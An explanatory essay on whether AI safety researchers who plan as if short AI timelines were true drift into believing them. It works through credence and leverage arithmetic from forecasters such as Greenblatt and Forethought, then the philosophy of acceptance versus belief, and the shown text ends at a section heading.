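# How acting as if an AI scenario were true can turn into believing it

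## What does it mean to act as if an AI scenario were true?

Acting as if an AI scenario were true means choosing projects, jobs or spending on the assumption that a particular future will arrive, such as one in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Many people who work on the risks of advanced AI plan this way. Some of them expect that future, while others think it probably won't happen but plan as if it will, because their work would matter most if it did.

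Acting as if an AI scenario were true can be sensible. But someone who works from that premise for a year or two, and hears colleagues do the same, may come to think the scenario likely without having learned anything that makes it likelier. Belief drift is a rise in someone's confidence in a scenario that comes from acting on it, arguing for it or repeating it, rather than from evidence for it. Whether this happens among people who forecast AI is an open question. Their confidence may instead have grown because AI has advanced faster than most of them expected.

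### Credences and timelines

Suppose an AI safety researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI companies will fully automate their own research before 2029. The 30% is her credence, the probability she assigns to a claim given everything she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a rough rule that ties credences to betting. If her credence is 0.3, she should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim turns out true. The rule has exceptions (a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet she expects to win), but it gives the 30% a meaning that doesn't depend on how she talks or what she works on.

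Her 30% is one part of her AI timelines, which are her probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. "Short timelines" put much of their probability on the next few years. People commonly summarize a distribution with either the modal year, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which arrival is 50% likely.

The modal year of a forecast, which is the single most likely one, can be far from the median. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modal year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some point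 after 2050. That long tail of later years pulls the median later without moving the peak. A forecaster can therefore name 2028 as the most likely year and also think, without contradiction, that 2028 will probably end without such AI arriving. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, also took its title from a modal year. In a note added that November, they explained that their medians were somewhat later.

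### From 30% to 56%

What our researcher should work on depends on leverage as well as her credence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Leverage also varies with the kind of work. The same note suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once may do most to prevent an AI takeover if AI research is automated by about 2027, whereas funders should focus on scenarios where this happens closer to 2035. Two people with identical credences can therefore plan for different decades without either making a mistake.

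Suppose our researcher thinks her work would count three times as much in the short scenario, say because fewer people would have had time to take up the problem. She multiplies each scenario's credence by its leverage, which gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the short scenario and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for everything else. She then divides each result by their total, 1.6, so that the shares add up to 100%. The short scenario's share is 56%, which is its decision weight, the share of her effort that should go to it.

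Splitting the effort makes sense even though 0.9 is bigger than 0.7, because the first month on a problem usually does more good than the fiftieth. If every doubling of effort on a scenario added the same amount of good, the best split would be exactly 56 to 44. If returns never fell off, she should put everything into the short scenario. Real work lies somewhere in between, so 56% is a sensible but rough rule of thumb.

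Nothing in this sum raises the 30%. She would still pay $30 for the ticket and not $56.

In 2026, a post on the blog Multiplier applied the same kind of calculation to a rough guess endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The guess was about when the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post counted work before 2029 as three times as effective as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares became 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The post's author warns that the multipliers may be totally wrong, but the example shows how much they can change the shares.

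The post's example is a two-year master's degree that would keep someone out of work until 2029 and then make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. On Greenblatt's unweighted figures, she loses 15 points by taking the degree and gains 18 (40% of the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036), so she should take it. On the weighted figures, she loses 44 points and gains about 17, so she shouldn't take it, even though the forecast is the same.

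Ord, writing for Forethought, defines hedging as leaning somewhat further towards early arrival than the raw probabilities warrant, and distinguishes it from betting on early arrival. Our researcher is hedging, because 44% of her effort still goes to the other worlds. Ord suspects, but is not sure, that the communities already working on the AI transition have gone past hedging. He is talking about how they spend their effort, not what they believe. The drift hypothesis is about how their effort might influence their beliefs.

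### How the slide would go

She starts by planning more than half of her week on the premise that automated AI research will arrive before 2029. She picks projects that produce results in two years and turns down those that need five. She also stops reconsidering the premise every morning, because otherwise she would get nothing done. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for planning in some context, whether or not one believes it.

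Next, she and her colleagues begin to speak in the scenario's terms. Everyone in their meetings knows the premise, so they shorten "If companies automate research before 2029, who will check the new models?" to "Who will check the models in 2028?" Ord describes a related habit among people who worry about AI risk, who talk a lot about short timelines because an early arrival would be "big if true" and has a decent chance of being true. More conservative people say that ten or twenty years is more likely than just a few, which is a claim about probability alone. The two groups can agree completely about the odds and still sound as if they disagree. Someone who hears a single sentence can't easily tell whether the speaker means that something is likely or that it would matter if it happened, and the researcher hears herself talk this way all day.

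Then somebody asks her how likely the short scenario is. She worked out the 30% once, a year ago, but she has used the 56% every week since, in grant applications and in arguments about whom to hire. She mistakes the 56% of her effort for a probability, answers "more likely than not", and believes it from then on.

Only that last move is a mistake, and it is easy to make because the arithmetic is the same as for learning from evidence. Suppose she saw a piece of news that was three times as likely to appear in a world heading for automated research before 2029 as in a world that wasn't. The standard rule is to multiply each credence by how likely the news was under that scenario and then rescale to 100%. That gives 0.3 × 3 against 0.7 × 1, so her credence should rise to 56%. Her leverage calculation uses the same numbers, but there the three measures how useful she would be, which has no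 bearing on which world she lives in.

Even a rise from 30% to 35% would count as drift if it came about in this way, though it stays below 50%. Drift can also lead towards longer timelines. A professor who trains doctoral students has to plan as if they will have time to graduate, and could come to expect later dates by the same steps.

Careful people may not drift this way at all. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives the example of players of the card game Magic who know they will probably lose but play for the few draws that would save them. They plan on the lucky card without expecting it, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks drift is inevitable. But it helps the card player that she knows what is in her deck and soon sees whether she has drawn the card. Our researcher can't count the possibilities in this way and may wait years for the result.

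### Other reasons a forecast might rise

Suppose she now sincerely gives the short scenario 56%. The most innocent explanation is that she learned something. People should change their credences when they get new evidence, and change them more when the evidence is surprising.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, recently provided a very clear example of updating on evidence. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given less than a 4%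 chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's report as the biggest single cause. They have spent years writing about early arrival, so habit may also have played a part, but they had recorded how unlikely they thought such a speed-up was before METR published its estimate.

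The same is true, though less clearly, of many others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most of them, including his own, were too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Anyone whose credence in short timelines rose over those months may simply have been responding to news of this progress.

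Feelings can also change a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a mother, Allison, who misreads the signs that her daughter has learning difficulties because she badly wants it not to be true, or badly fears that it is. Wishful and fearful thinking start from how a person feels about a claim, whereas drift starts from acting on it, so drift could affect a researcher who has no strong feelings about 2029 either way. Drift can also involve feelings, though. Someone who has given up a degree because of short timelines may begin to hope that she was right to. If that hope then raises her credence, the change still counts as drift because it began with her planning.

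The same entry describes an even closer case. An atheist tries to make herself believe in God because belief looks like the best bet if God exists, and "the tendency to believe what one practices" is one of the things that can help her succeed. Unlike our researcher, who wants an accurate forecast, she wants the belief from the start. But if the tendency exists, there is no obvious reason it would affect only people who want it to. The example comes from philosophy and doesn't show how strong the tendency is.

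Deliberate exaggeration is different again, because the speaker's belief doesn't change. To get a minister's attention, a researcher might tell him that automated research before 2029 is "more likely than not". If she would still pay only $30 for the ticket, she has misled him without changing her own estimate.

### What would count, and why it is hard to see

A rise in credence counts as drift only if the person's belief has changed, not just what she says, and only if she would not have had the same rise after meeting the same evidence while planning on something else. An ideal test would take a group of researchers who all start with a credence of 30%, randomly assign half to plan on short timelines and half on long ones, give everyone the same news for a year, and then ask for their credences again. Outside an experiment, people choose their own scenarios, and those who already lean towards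 short timelines are the most likely to plan on them.

Behaviour doesn't show how likely someone thinks a scenario is either. Somebody who gives 56% of her effort to a scenario may hold a credence of 30% with a leverage of three, or a credence of 56% with a leverage of one. Published forecasts are better evidence, provided they are comparable. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several news articles had compared its old modal year with its newer medians, which makes a change of statistic look like a change of mind. The group also separates its model's output from its members' all-things-considered forecasts, which adjust for what the model leaves out. Anyone looking for drift has to compare the same statistic, from the same type of forecast, for the same level of AI.

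Planning on a scenario also leads people to evidence about it, a complication that record-keeping can't remove. Our researcher now reads every report on automated AI research, and some of what she finds is real news that should change how likely she thinks the scenario is. She is learning from it as long as she allows for having looked mostly in one place. But if she counts each supporting report as though she had come across it by chance, part of the rise in her confidence is drift, and she would have trouble saying how much.

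Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has published a history of his median forecast for human-level AI, which moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year. In 2021 he was already discounting the field's short timelines because it attracts people who hold them. Writing a year and a half after the 2024 change, he says he forgets why he made it, but thinks it was at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He couldn't say whether he had learned from arguments he hadn't weighed before or had just come to see 2035 as normal.

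## Why do some people plan on short timelines they think unlikely?

In a short 2026 post, *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people who work on AI safety should perhaps focus on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which they give advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving. People who take this advice are planning around a date by which they think advanced AI probably won't have arrived.

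Some people plan on short timelines they think unlikely because of the leverage argument, which holds that an hour of safety work does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, and that the difference may be large enough to make up for the lower odds. Its supporters point out that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. They add that they already know which companies would build the AI, and that nearby problems are easier to work on. These points are plausible, but people have used some of them to argue for later dates.

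### The premises

An extra person working on AI safety will matter more if AI companies fully automate their research in 2028 than if they do so in 2045. Most of the people who will have worked on making automation in 2028 safe are already working on it, but by 2045 a new generation of researchers will have joined them, probably with governments and far more money. People can also still prepare for 2045 in 2035, when it will be too late to prepare for 2028. Delaney adds that someone who wrongly planned for an early arrival has time to change course, while someone who made the opposite mistake has much less. The exception is slow work, such as building a community of researchers, which nobody can rush at the end.

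Later scenarios may not always be less neglected, though. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked on the forum LessWrong whether he should be more inclined to act as if timelines were short (*What considerations influence whether I have more influence*). One answer was that if AI arrived very late, it would be after a collapse of interest in AI, which might lead people to dismiss those working in AI safety as doomsayers. On that view, the very early and very late scenarios are the most neglected.

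The premise about companies comes from the same discussion. If AI arrives soon, people have a good idea which projects will build it, and some safety researchers already work there. If it takes decades, a less sympathetic company or a national government may build it instead. This premise matters most to people with access to those projects. One respondent expected to have little influence if AI arrived extremely early, so they planned to focus on dates more than four years away.

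Kokotajlo wrote that he was rethinking his priorities because his timelines had been getting shorter. This is the reverse of drift, in which someone comes to believe a scenario after acting as if it were true.

The premise about danger is the trickiest, because a high risk gives people leverage only if they can reduce it. Delaney describes how this premise can favor planning for either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall may think that most of the remaining danger lies in unusually early arrivals, with the typical catastrophe happening around her 20th percentile date for AI's arrival. She should focus on short timelines. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may conclude that humanity's best chance is for AI to come late, and focus on that scenario. Both can agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still plan for different decades.

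Another argument for planning on short timelines is that nearby problems are easier to work on. If AI research is two years from full automation, companies will probably automate it with something like today's methods, and a safety researcher can test her ideas on today's models. If full automation comes in 2045, she has to guess at the methods, the companies and the governments. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, because it might address the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it.

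Ord's advice in 2014 was nearly the opposite of what follows from the leverage argument. He thought most of the danger was decades away. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. So he wanted people to spend the next ten years mostly on choosing priorities, gaining skills and recruiting others, and to leave most of the technical research until later. He estimated that an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

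### The 2015 calculation

Ord's advice depends on AI being far off. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how that advice changes if nobody knows when AI will arrive. He considered two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later").

He assumed that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will ever get. If a problem that arrives later will get ten times as much work as one that arrives soon, an extra year on the earlier problem is worth ten times as much, before accounting for how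 likely each scenario is.

His first model multiplies three ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here S means soon and L means later. The variable v is the value of extra work, p is the probability of having to face the problem, r is the total effort the problem will receive, and n is how useful present work is, given people's limited foresight.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. So these researchers typically thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but under the model, extra work on the soon scenario was still about three times as valuable.

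That result depends mostly on the median guess of 10, but the five people's guesses for that ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, the answer falls to about 0.5, which favors later work. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

The first model also leaves out Ord's main point, that work today can attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that the effort on each problem grows exponentially, so that a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the solution is needed. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done, since a small field is easier to enlarge by 1%. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66. On this model, work on the later problem is about 1.5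 times as valuable as work on the sooner one.

He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded only that the field should probably pay more attention to early arrival. That weak conclusion seems about right for an argument that depends on a few guesses. The inputs are also out of date. He counted arrival by 2035 as "soon", but people now treat that date as a medium timeline, and far more people work on AI safety today than in 2015.

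### Greenblatt's version

Ryan Greenblatt wrote a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which came out in March 2026. He agreed that forecasts should spread over many years, but argued that most people working on AI risk, or at least most of the best ones, should focus on short timelines anyway.

He gives mostly familiar reasons for thinking that short timelines have more leverage. Fewer people are working on them, the world will have changed less, and they are riskier, though he notes that this last reason depends on his views about the risk and about which work is most useful. His psychological reason is that it is easier to operate in "near mode" when aiming at an early date. Near mode is an informal name for the concrete, practical way people think about things close at hand, as opposed to the vaguer, more idealised way they think about distant ones. He expects this to have several benefits,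 mostly from avoiding cognitive biases, but doesn't list them.

A plan for 2028 has to name the people who will carry it out and the models they will test, so colleagues can quickly see if it makes no sense, while a plan for 2045 can stay vague for years. But of all the parts of the leverage argument, this benefit comes closest to the worry about drifting from acting as if a scenario were true into believing it, because planners get the benefit by thinking of an early arrival as real and about to happen.

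Greenblatt's case depends on probability as well as leverage. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. At a credence of 25%, a leverage of three is enough to give the earliest scenario half the decision weight. Someone with a credence of 5% would need a leverage of 19, and someone with 1% would need 99. The argument will therefore tend to convince people who already think an early arrival is fairly likely, even if they think it less likely than not.

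Some of them no longer need the argument, because they now think short timelines are likely. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project shifted to the view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. They could reasonably plan on that year even if their work would matter equally in every scenario.

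Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI arrives sooner. This is often true of technical research on current models, but less clearly true of a whole field's effort, because some preparations for a late arrival have to start early, and a field that always works on the next three years may never start them.

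### Forethought's reply

Two months before Ord's essay, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill questioned the leverage argument in Forethought's note on short timelines. They accept that early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but argue that leverage also depends on much else.

They compare three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research:

- **By the end of 2027**, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Progress afterwards is very fast, most governments have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreements exist. The safety community has plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
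- **By the end of 2035**, the leader is probably still American but could well be Chinese, and today's top companies may have lost their places. Governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
- **By the end of 2045**, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had almost two more decades to understand the problem, and may have a long period in which they can use human-level AI to help them.

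Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of lowering the risk of takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

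The premise about danger still favours planning on short timelines for people working to prevent takeover, because a high risk of takeover leaves them more risk to remove. But it counts against planning on them for people trying to improve what comes afterwards, because a takeover would wipe out the benefits of their work.

It also means that people working to prevent takeover need to ask how good a future they would be saving. To estimate this, Taylor and MacAskill both guessed the chance that humanity would clear each of four hurdles on the way to a nearly ideal future. Each guess assumes that there has been no takeover and that humanity has already cleared the hurdles higher in the table.

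| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and trade successfully with people who have other values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
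| Estimated value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's 76% in the first row is an example of how they reached these figures. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. The combined risk of these two outcomes is about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2035, she lowers the American coup risk to 10% but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 30%.

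By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more if automation comes by 2035 rather than by 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. They summarise this as 30–50%. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario must cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

The researcher in the earlier example gave an early arrival a 30% chance and thought her work would count three times as much there. If she meant that she could reduce the risk of takeover three times as much, she left out how much the future would be worth. Correcting for that with the two authors' figures, and treating every later arrival like 2035, lowers her leverage from 3 to between 1.9 and 2.3. Her decision weight for the early scenario then falls from 56% to between 45% and 50%. She would still put much more effort into that scenario than its probability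 alone would justify.

The estimates are shaky. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, though 2035 still ranks first. Taylor and MacAskill also disagree about the overall value of the future by a factor of about five in the 2027 scenario, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about whether people in power will have good enough values. They both count only futures close to the best possible. Someone who thinks a merely decent future is worth nearly as much would find a smaller gap between the dates.

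Taylor and MacAskill describe many of their numbers as guesses and say that guessing on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. They first expected the future to be better on longer timelines, but became less sure once they considered that China might gain influence. They trust the numbers less than the general point that leverage depends on the value of what people save as well as on how much risk they can remove.

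### Different advice for researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately should still plan on short timelines. If automation comes by 2027, the field will be short of skilled people and have little time to train more. An expert already at work could plausibly remove 50% more risk than she could in the 2035 scenario, which is about enough to pass their threshold.

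Taylor and MacAskill advise funders, though, to aim closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because new organisations take time to set up and new staff take time to learn. By 2035 funders could have expanded gradually, and they might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers to work on safety. Their resources could also grow in the meantime. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown 10–25% a year. Eight years of such growth would multiply its resources by between two and six.

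They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan on longer timelines, such as 2045. They expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to be higher by then, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably advance more slowly once it can do its own research. They aren't sure whether those people could improve the future more in 2045 than in 2027, since those people would understand the problems better but might have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

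Greenblatt and Forethought disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both think that an experienced researcher working to prevent an AI takeover should probably focus on short timelines. They differ mainly over how much of the field's effort should go into improving the future in other ways. Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of the work should have this aim and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He currently doubts both claims, but says he is very uncertain.

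### What follows if the argument is right

People can use the leverage argument, if it is sound, to decide how to divide their effort, but not to estimate when AI will arrive. Users of Cotton-Barratt's formula have to supply the relative probability of the two scenarios themselves. His colleagues' median guess was 0.22 before he did the multiplication, and the answer of 3.3 was no reason for them to change it.

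The one exception is that some choices about effort change the speed of AI development itself. A company may reason that powerful AI is coming soon, decide that it should be at the frontier to make the technology safe, and bring the date forward by joining the race. Its heavy spending can then give an observer reason to expect AI earlier, even though its reasoning about leverage isn't evidence in itself.

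The argument also doesn't justify calling the planning date a forecast. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) proposes that people discussing timelines should ask what people can do to shape the outcome, not only what AI will be able to do. That question is useful to someone choosing a job, but the answer is a date for planning, which a listener may easily mistake for a prediction. Cotton-Barratt warned of a similar danger in 2015. If work on early arrival grew too large and the people doing it seemed confident, they might look silly when AI failed to appear on schedule, and then find it harder to get attention for the likelier case that AI comes later.

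He also noticed that the argument is hard to live by. Suppose someone gives an early arrival a 1% chance and works on it because the leverage is enormous. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back and think the chance was close to zero. He wrote that it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste afterwards. That person would find those years much easier if they came to believe that AI really was about to arrive.

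## Can someone plan on a scenario without believing it?

People often plan on things they don't believe. A driver may leave for the airport as if the traffic will be terrible and still be surprised if it is. Several philosophers have argued that this attitude, called acceptance, differs from belief. If they are right, our researcher makes no mistake by working on the premise that companies will automate AI research before 2029 while thinking that they probably won't. It is less clear that she could keep this up for years.

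### The builder's budget

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Michael Bratman argued that people's practical reasoning depends on more than their beliefs. In one of his examples, which Paglieri quotes in full in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, someone planning a large construction project must decide whether to do it all at once or in two parts. Her subcontractors can only give her a range of possible costs. To be safe, she takes it for granted that each of them will cost the top of the range, and then checks whether she has the money. She would reason differently if someone offered her a bet on the actual total.

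Suppose three subcontractors each quote her £4,000 to £6,000, and she budgets £18,000. If each has a one-in-ten chance of ending up near the top of the range, and the costs don't affect one another, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. If she had to bet on the total, she would guess about £15,000. Her bet shows what she believes, just as the $100 ticket does for our researcher.

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) lists four differences that Bratman draws between belief and acceptance. Beliefs are supposed to be true, but a person can have good reasons to accept a claim that aren't evidence for it. People also can't normally believe something just by deciding to. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, says he couldn't believe that his trousers were on fire even if someone paid him a lot of money. The builder, though, can decide to budget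 for £18,000.

Belief also stays the same from one context to another. In another of Engel's examples, it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays, but not on Sundays, that Hong Kong is a noisy town. But the builder can use the top estimate when she checks her savings and the middle one when a friend asks what the house will cost. A person's beliefs should also fit together, while the things she accepts in different contexts don't have to. Our researcher can choose projects as if automation will come before 2029 and pay into a pension as if it won't.

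Bratman thought there were several kinds of reason to accept something one doesn't believe. The builder's reason is that running out of money halfway through would be much worse than having some left over. Other people want to simplify their reasoning, cooperate with a group or stay loyal to a friend. Sometimes a person can't plan at all without accepting a premise. In a case Paglieri quotes, a soldier writes a letter in the morning saying he doubts he will live through the day, and then plans his tour of the battlefield assuming he will be alive to carry it out. Our researcher has at least three of these reasons. She thinks her work matters more if AI comes early, her colleagues need a common premise, and she can't reopen the question every morning.

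L. Jonathan Cohen, who wrote about the distinction at around the same time, defined acceptance as a policy. In the definition Engel quotes, a person who accepts a claim reasons from it in a given situation, whether or not it feels true to her. His example is a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent in order to defend him.

For Cohen, people accept whatever they use as a premise, whether or not they believe it. Bratman treats belief as the default and acceptance as an adjustment people make to it when they have a reason. The difference matters for drift because, on Cohen's account, our researcher accepts early automation while she doubts it and still accepts it if she comes to believe it. The way she works doesn't have to change when her belief does, so she and her colleagues would have little reason to notice the shift.

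Cohen also thought that accepting a claim, unlike believing it, commits someone to accepting whatever she can see follows from it. That makes it hard to accept a far-reaching premise in only one context. If companies will automate AI research before 2029, a five-year grant is probably pointless, as is training doctoral students who will graduate in 2031, and paying into a pension may start to look doubtful too.

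### Accepting a probability

Our researcher gives early automation 56% of her effort, though, so she isn't planning as if it were certain. Lennertz argues that people can accept a probability, not just a plain claim, and he uses this idea to solve a puzzle about vague credences.

Suppose someone can say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. A friend offers her a bet that costs her $10 if it rains and pays her $15 if it doesn't, and then another bet with the payoffs reversed. If she takes both, she is sure to make $5. But if she uses 80% to judge the bet against rain, she expects to lose $5. If she then uses 10% to judge the bet on rain, she expects to lose $7.50. So she turns both down and gives up a certain $5.

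Lennertz, who builds on work by the philosopher Sarah Moss, replies that someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% has to accept a single number in order to decide, and that switching it back and forth defeats the purpose of accepting one. Her credence still ranges from 10% to 80% after she accepts the number. Similarly, a forecaster may think a probability is "somewhere between 15% and 45%" and enter 30% in a spreadsheet.

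Lennertz thinks it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside one's own range, but he allows exceptions. Suppose your partner won't help you look for your keys unless you accept a 25% chance that they are in your office. You think the chance is 1–5%, but it may be rational to accept 25% to get the help. Similarly, the research team member who gives early automation a 30% chance might agree to treat it as 56% likely because she would rather get on with the work than argue.

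An accepted probability is likely easier to mistake for a belief than an accepted claim is. When the lawyer tells the jury that her client is innocent, she can hardly fail to notice that she is contradicting her own opinion. Our researcher also contradicts her opinion when she says "56%", but that figure and her own estimate are both middling chances of the same event, so they feel much alike.

In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) describes a case where it is hard to tell planning on something from believing it. Amy knows that the post office delivered her package if and only if a certain enormous prime ends in 1 or 3. She could work out the last digit from what she already knows, so she thinks the probability given her evidence is either 0% or 100%. But she hasn't done the multiplication, so she accepts 50% and will bet at even odds or ring her neighbour to ask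 about the package on that basis.

Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's 50% is a real credence. If it isn't, he says, we can see why people would mistake it for one, because she uses it in the same way for bets and decisions. If it is, then someone who used 56% for every decision, including bets, would have a credence of 56%. Our researcher isn't in that position, because she would still pay only $30 for the ticket. But nobody at work offers her such bets, so she could go a long time without using the 30%.

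### Keeping it up for years

Bratman and Cohen describe what acceptance is for, but not how anyone manages to act on one thing while believing another. Laura Soter tries to explain this in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*. A belief normally has automatic effects on what a person infers, notices and does. To accept something different, she has to watch for when the belief is about to have these effects, block them, and steer her thinking towards the accepted claim. Soter calls the blocking "gating".

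Accepting something without believing it isn't hard for an hour. Soter imagines deciding to accept that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch. She would arrive a few minutes early, make no backup plan and stop herself from thinking about all the times the friend was late. It is much harder for a father who believes his child is lying about something serious but decides to accept what the child says in general. His belief could affect almost anything he thinks or does about the child, so he has to keep watching for its influence.

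Our researcher's case is somewhere between these. She thinks automation before 2029 is unlikely, so good five-year projects will keep looking attractive to her, and she has to notice this and turn them down. When a colleague asks what she expects to be doing in 2032, she has to remember whether he is asking about the scenario she is planning on or what she actually thinks will happen.

Soter's evidence that people can do this comes from research on emotions. Someone who keeps a straight face at a disgusting sight still feels the disgust and blocks only its effects. Psychologists have found that this kind of suppression takes effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks, and they have linked relying on it in daily life to feeling worse. Soter is arguing by analogy, since these studies were about suppressing emotions, not beliefs. But the analogy is reasonable, and it suggests several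 things that might happen to someone who had to block a belief's effects all day for years.

She might lapse. Soter expects people to fall back on what they really believe when they are distracted or busy with something difficult. Our researcher would then agree to the five-year project because, on a tired afternoon, she decided based on what she really believed. This is the opposite of drift, since she keeps her belief but fails to follow the plan.

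Or she might find it easier to change the belief. Psychologists generally think that people cope better in the long run by changing how they see a situation before an emotion arises than by hiding the emotion afterwards. Similarly, Soter suggests that someone who expects to accept a claim for a long time and in every part of her life may find it easier to get herself to believe it, by searching for new evidence or reinterpreting the old. Soter adds that this may not work and that the resulting belief may be suspect.

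Her belief could also change without her trying to change it. Soter points out that accepting a claim for a long time affects what a person pays attention to and what evidence she gathers, so she may end up with different beliefs from someone who never accepted it. This nearly describes drift, although Soter makes the point in passing and cites no study of it. Some of the change could also be honest learning.

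Soter thinks people might get better at acceptance with practice, or even do it out of habit, but leaves the question for future work. In Soter's view, a believer and a perfectly successful accepter could reason and act in exactly the same way, though the accepter has to produce every part of that reasoning and behavior deliberately. A habit would make this easier for our researcher, but once thinking in terms of 2028 took no effort, she would lose one of the few ways she can tell by introspection that she doesn't believe the scenario.

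Soter also says that acceptance gets harder the further it departs from the evidence. Someone who gives early automation a 1% chance and devotes a career to it has far more to block than someone who gives it 30%. If the strain of blocking leads people to change their beliefs, those who plan on the scenarios they think least likely should be the most tempted to do so. They also have the most evidence against the belief they would find convenient, but that evidence may have little force from day to day. Soter notes that people can more easily hold on to a false belief about the origins of the universe than one about how well they sing, because everyday life rarely contradicts beliefs about the universe. A belief about 2029 can't be conclusively tested until then, although news about AI can count for or against it long before.

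### Two philosophers who doubt the distinction

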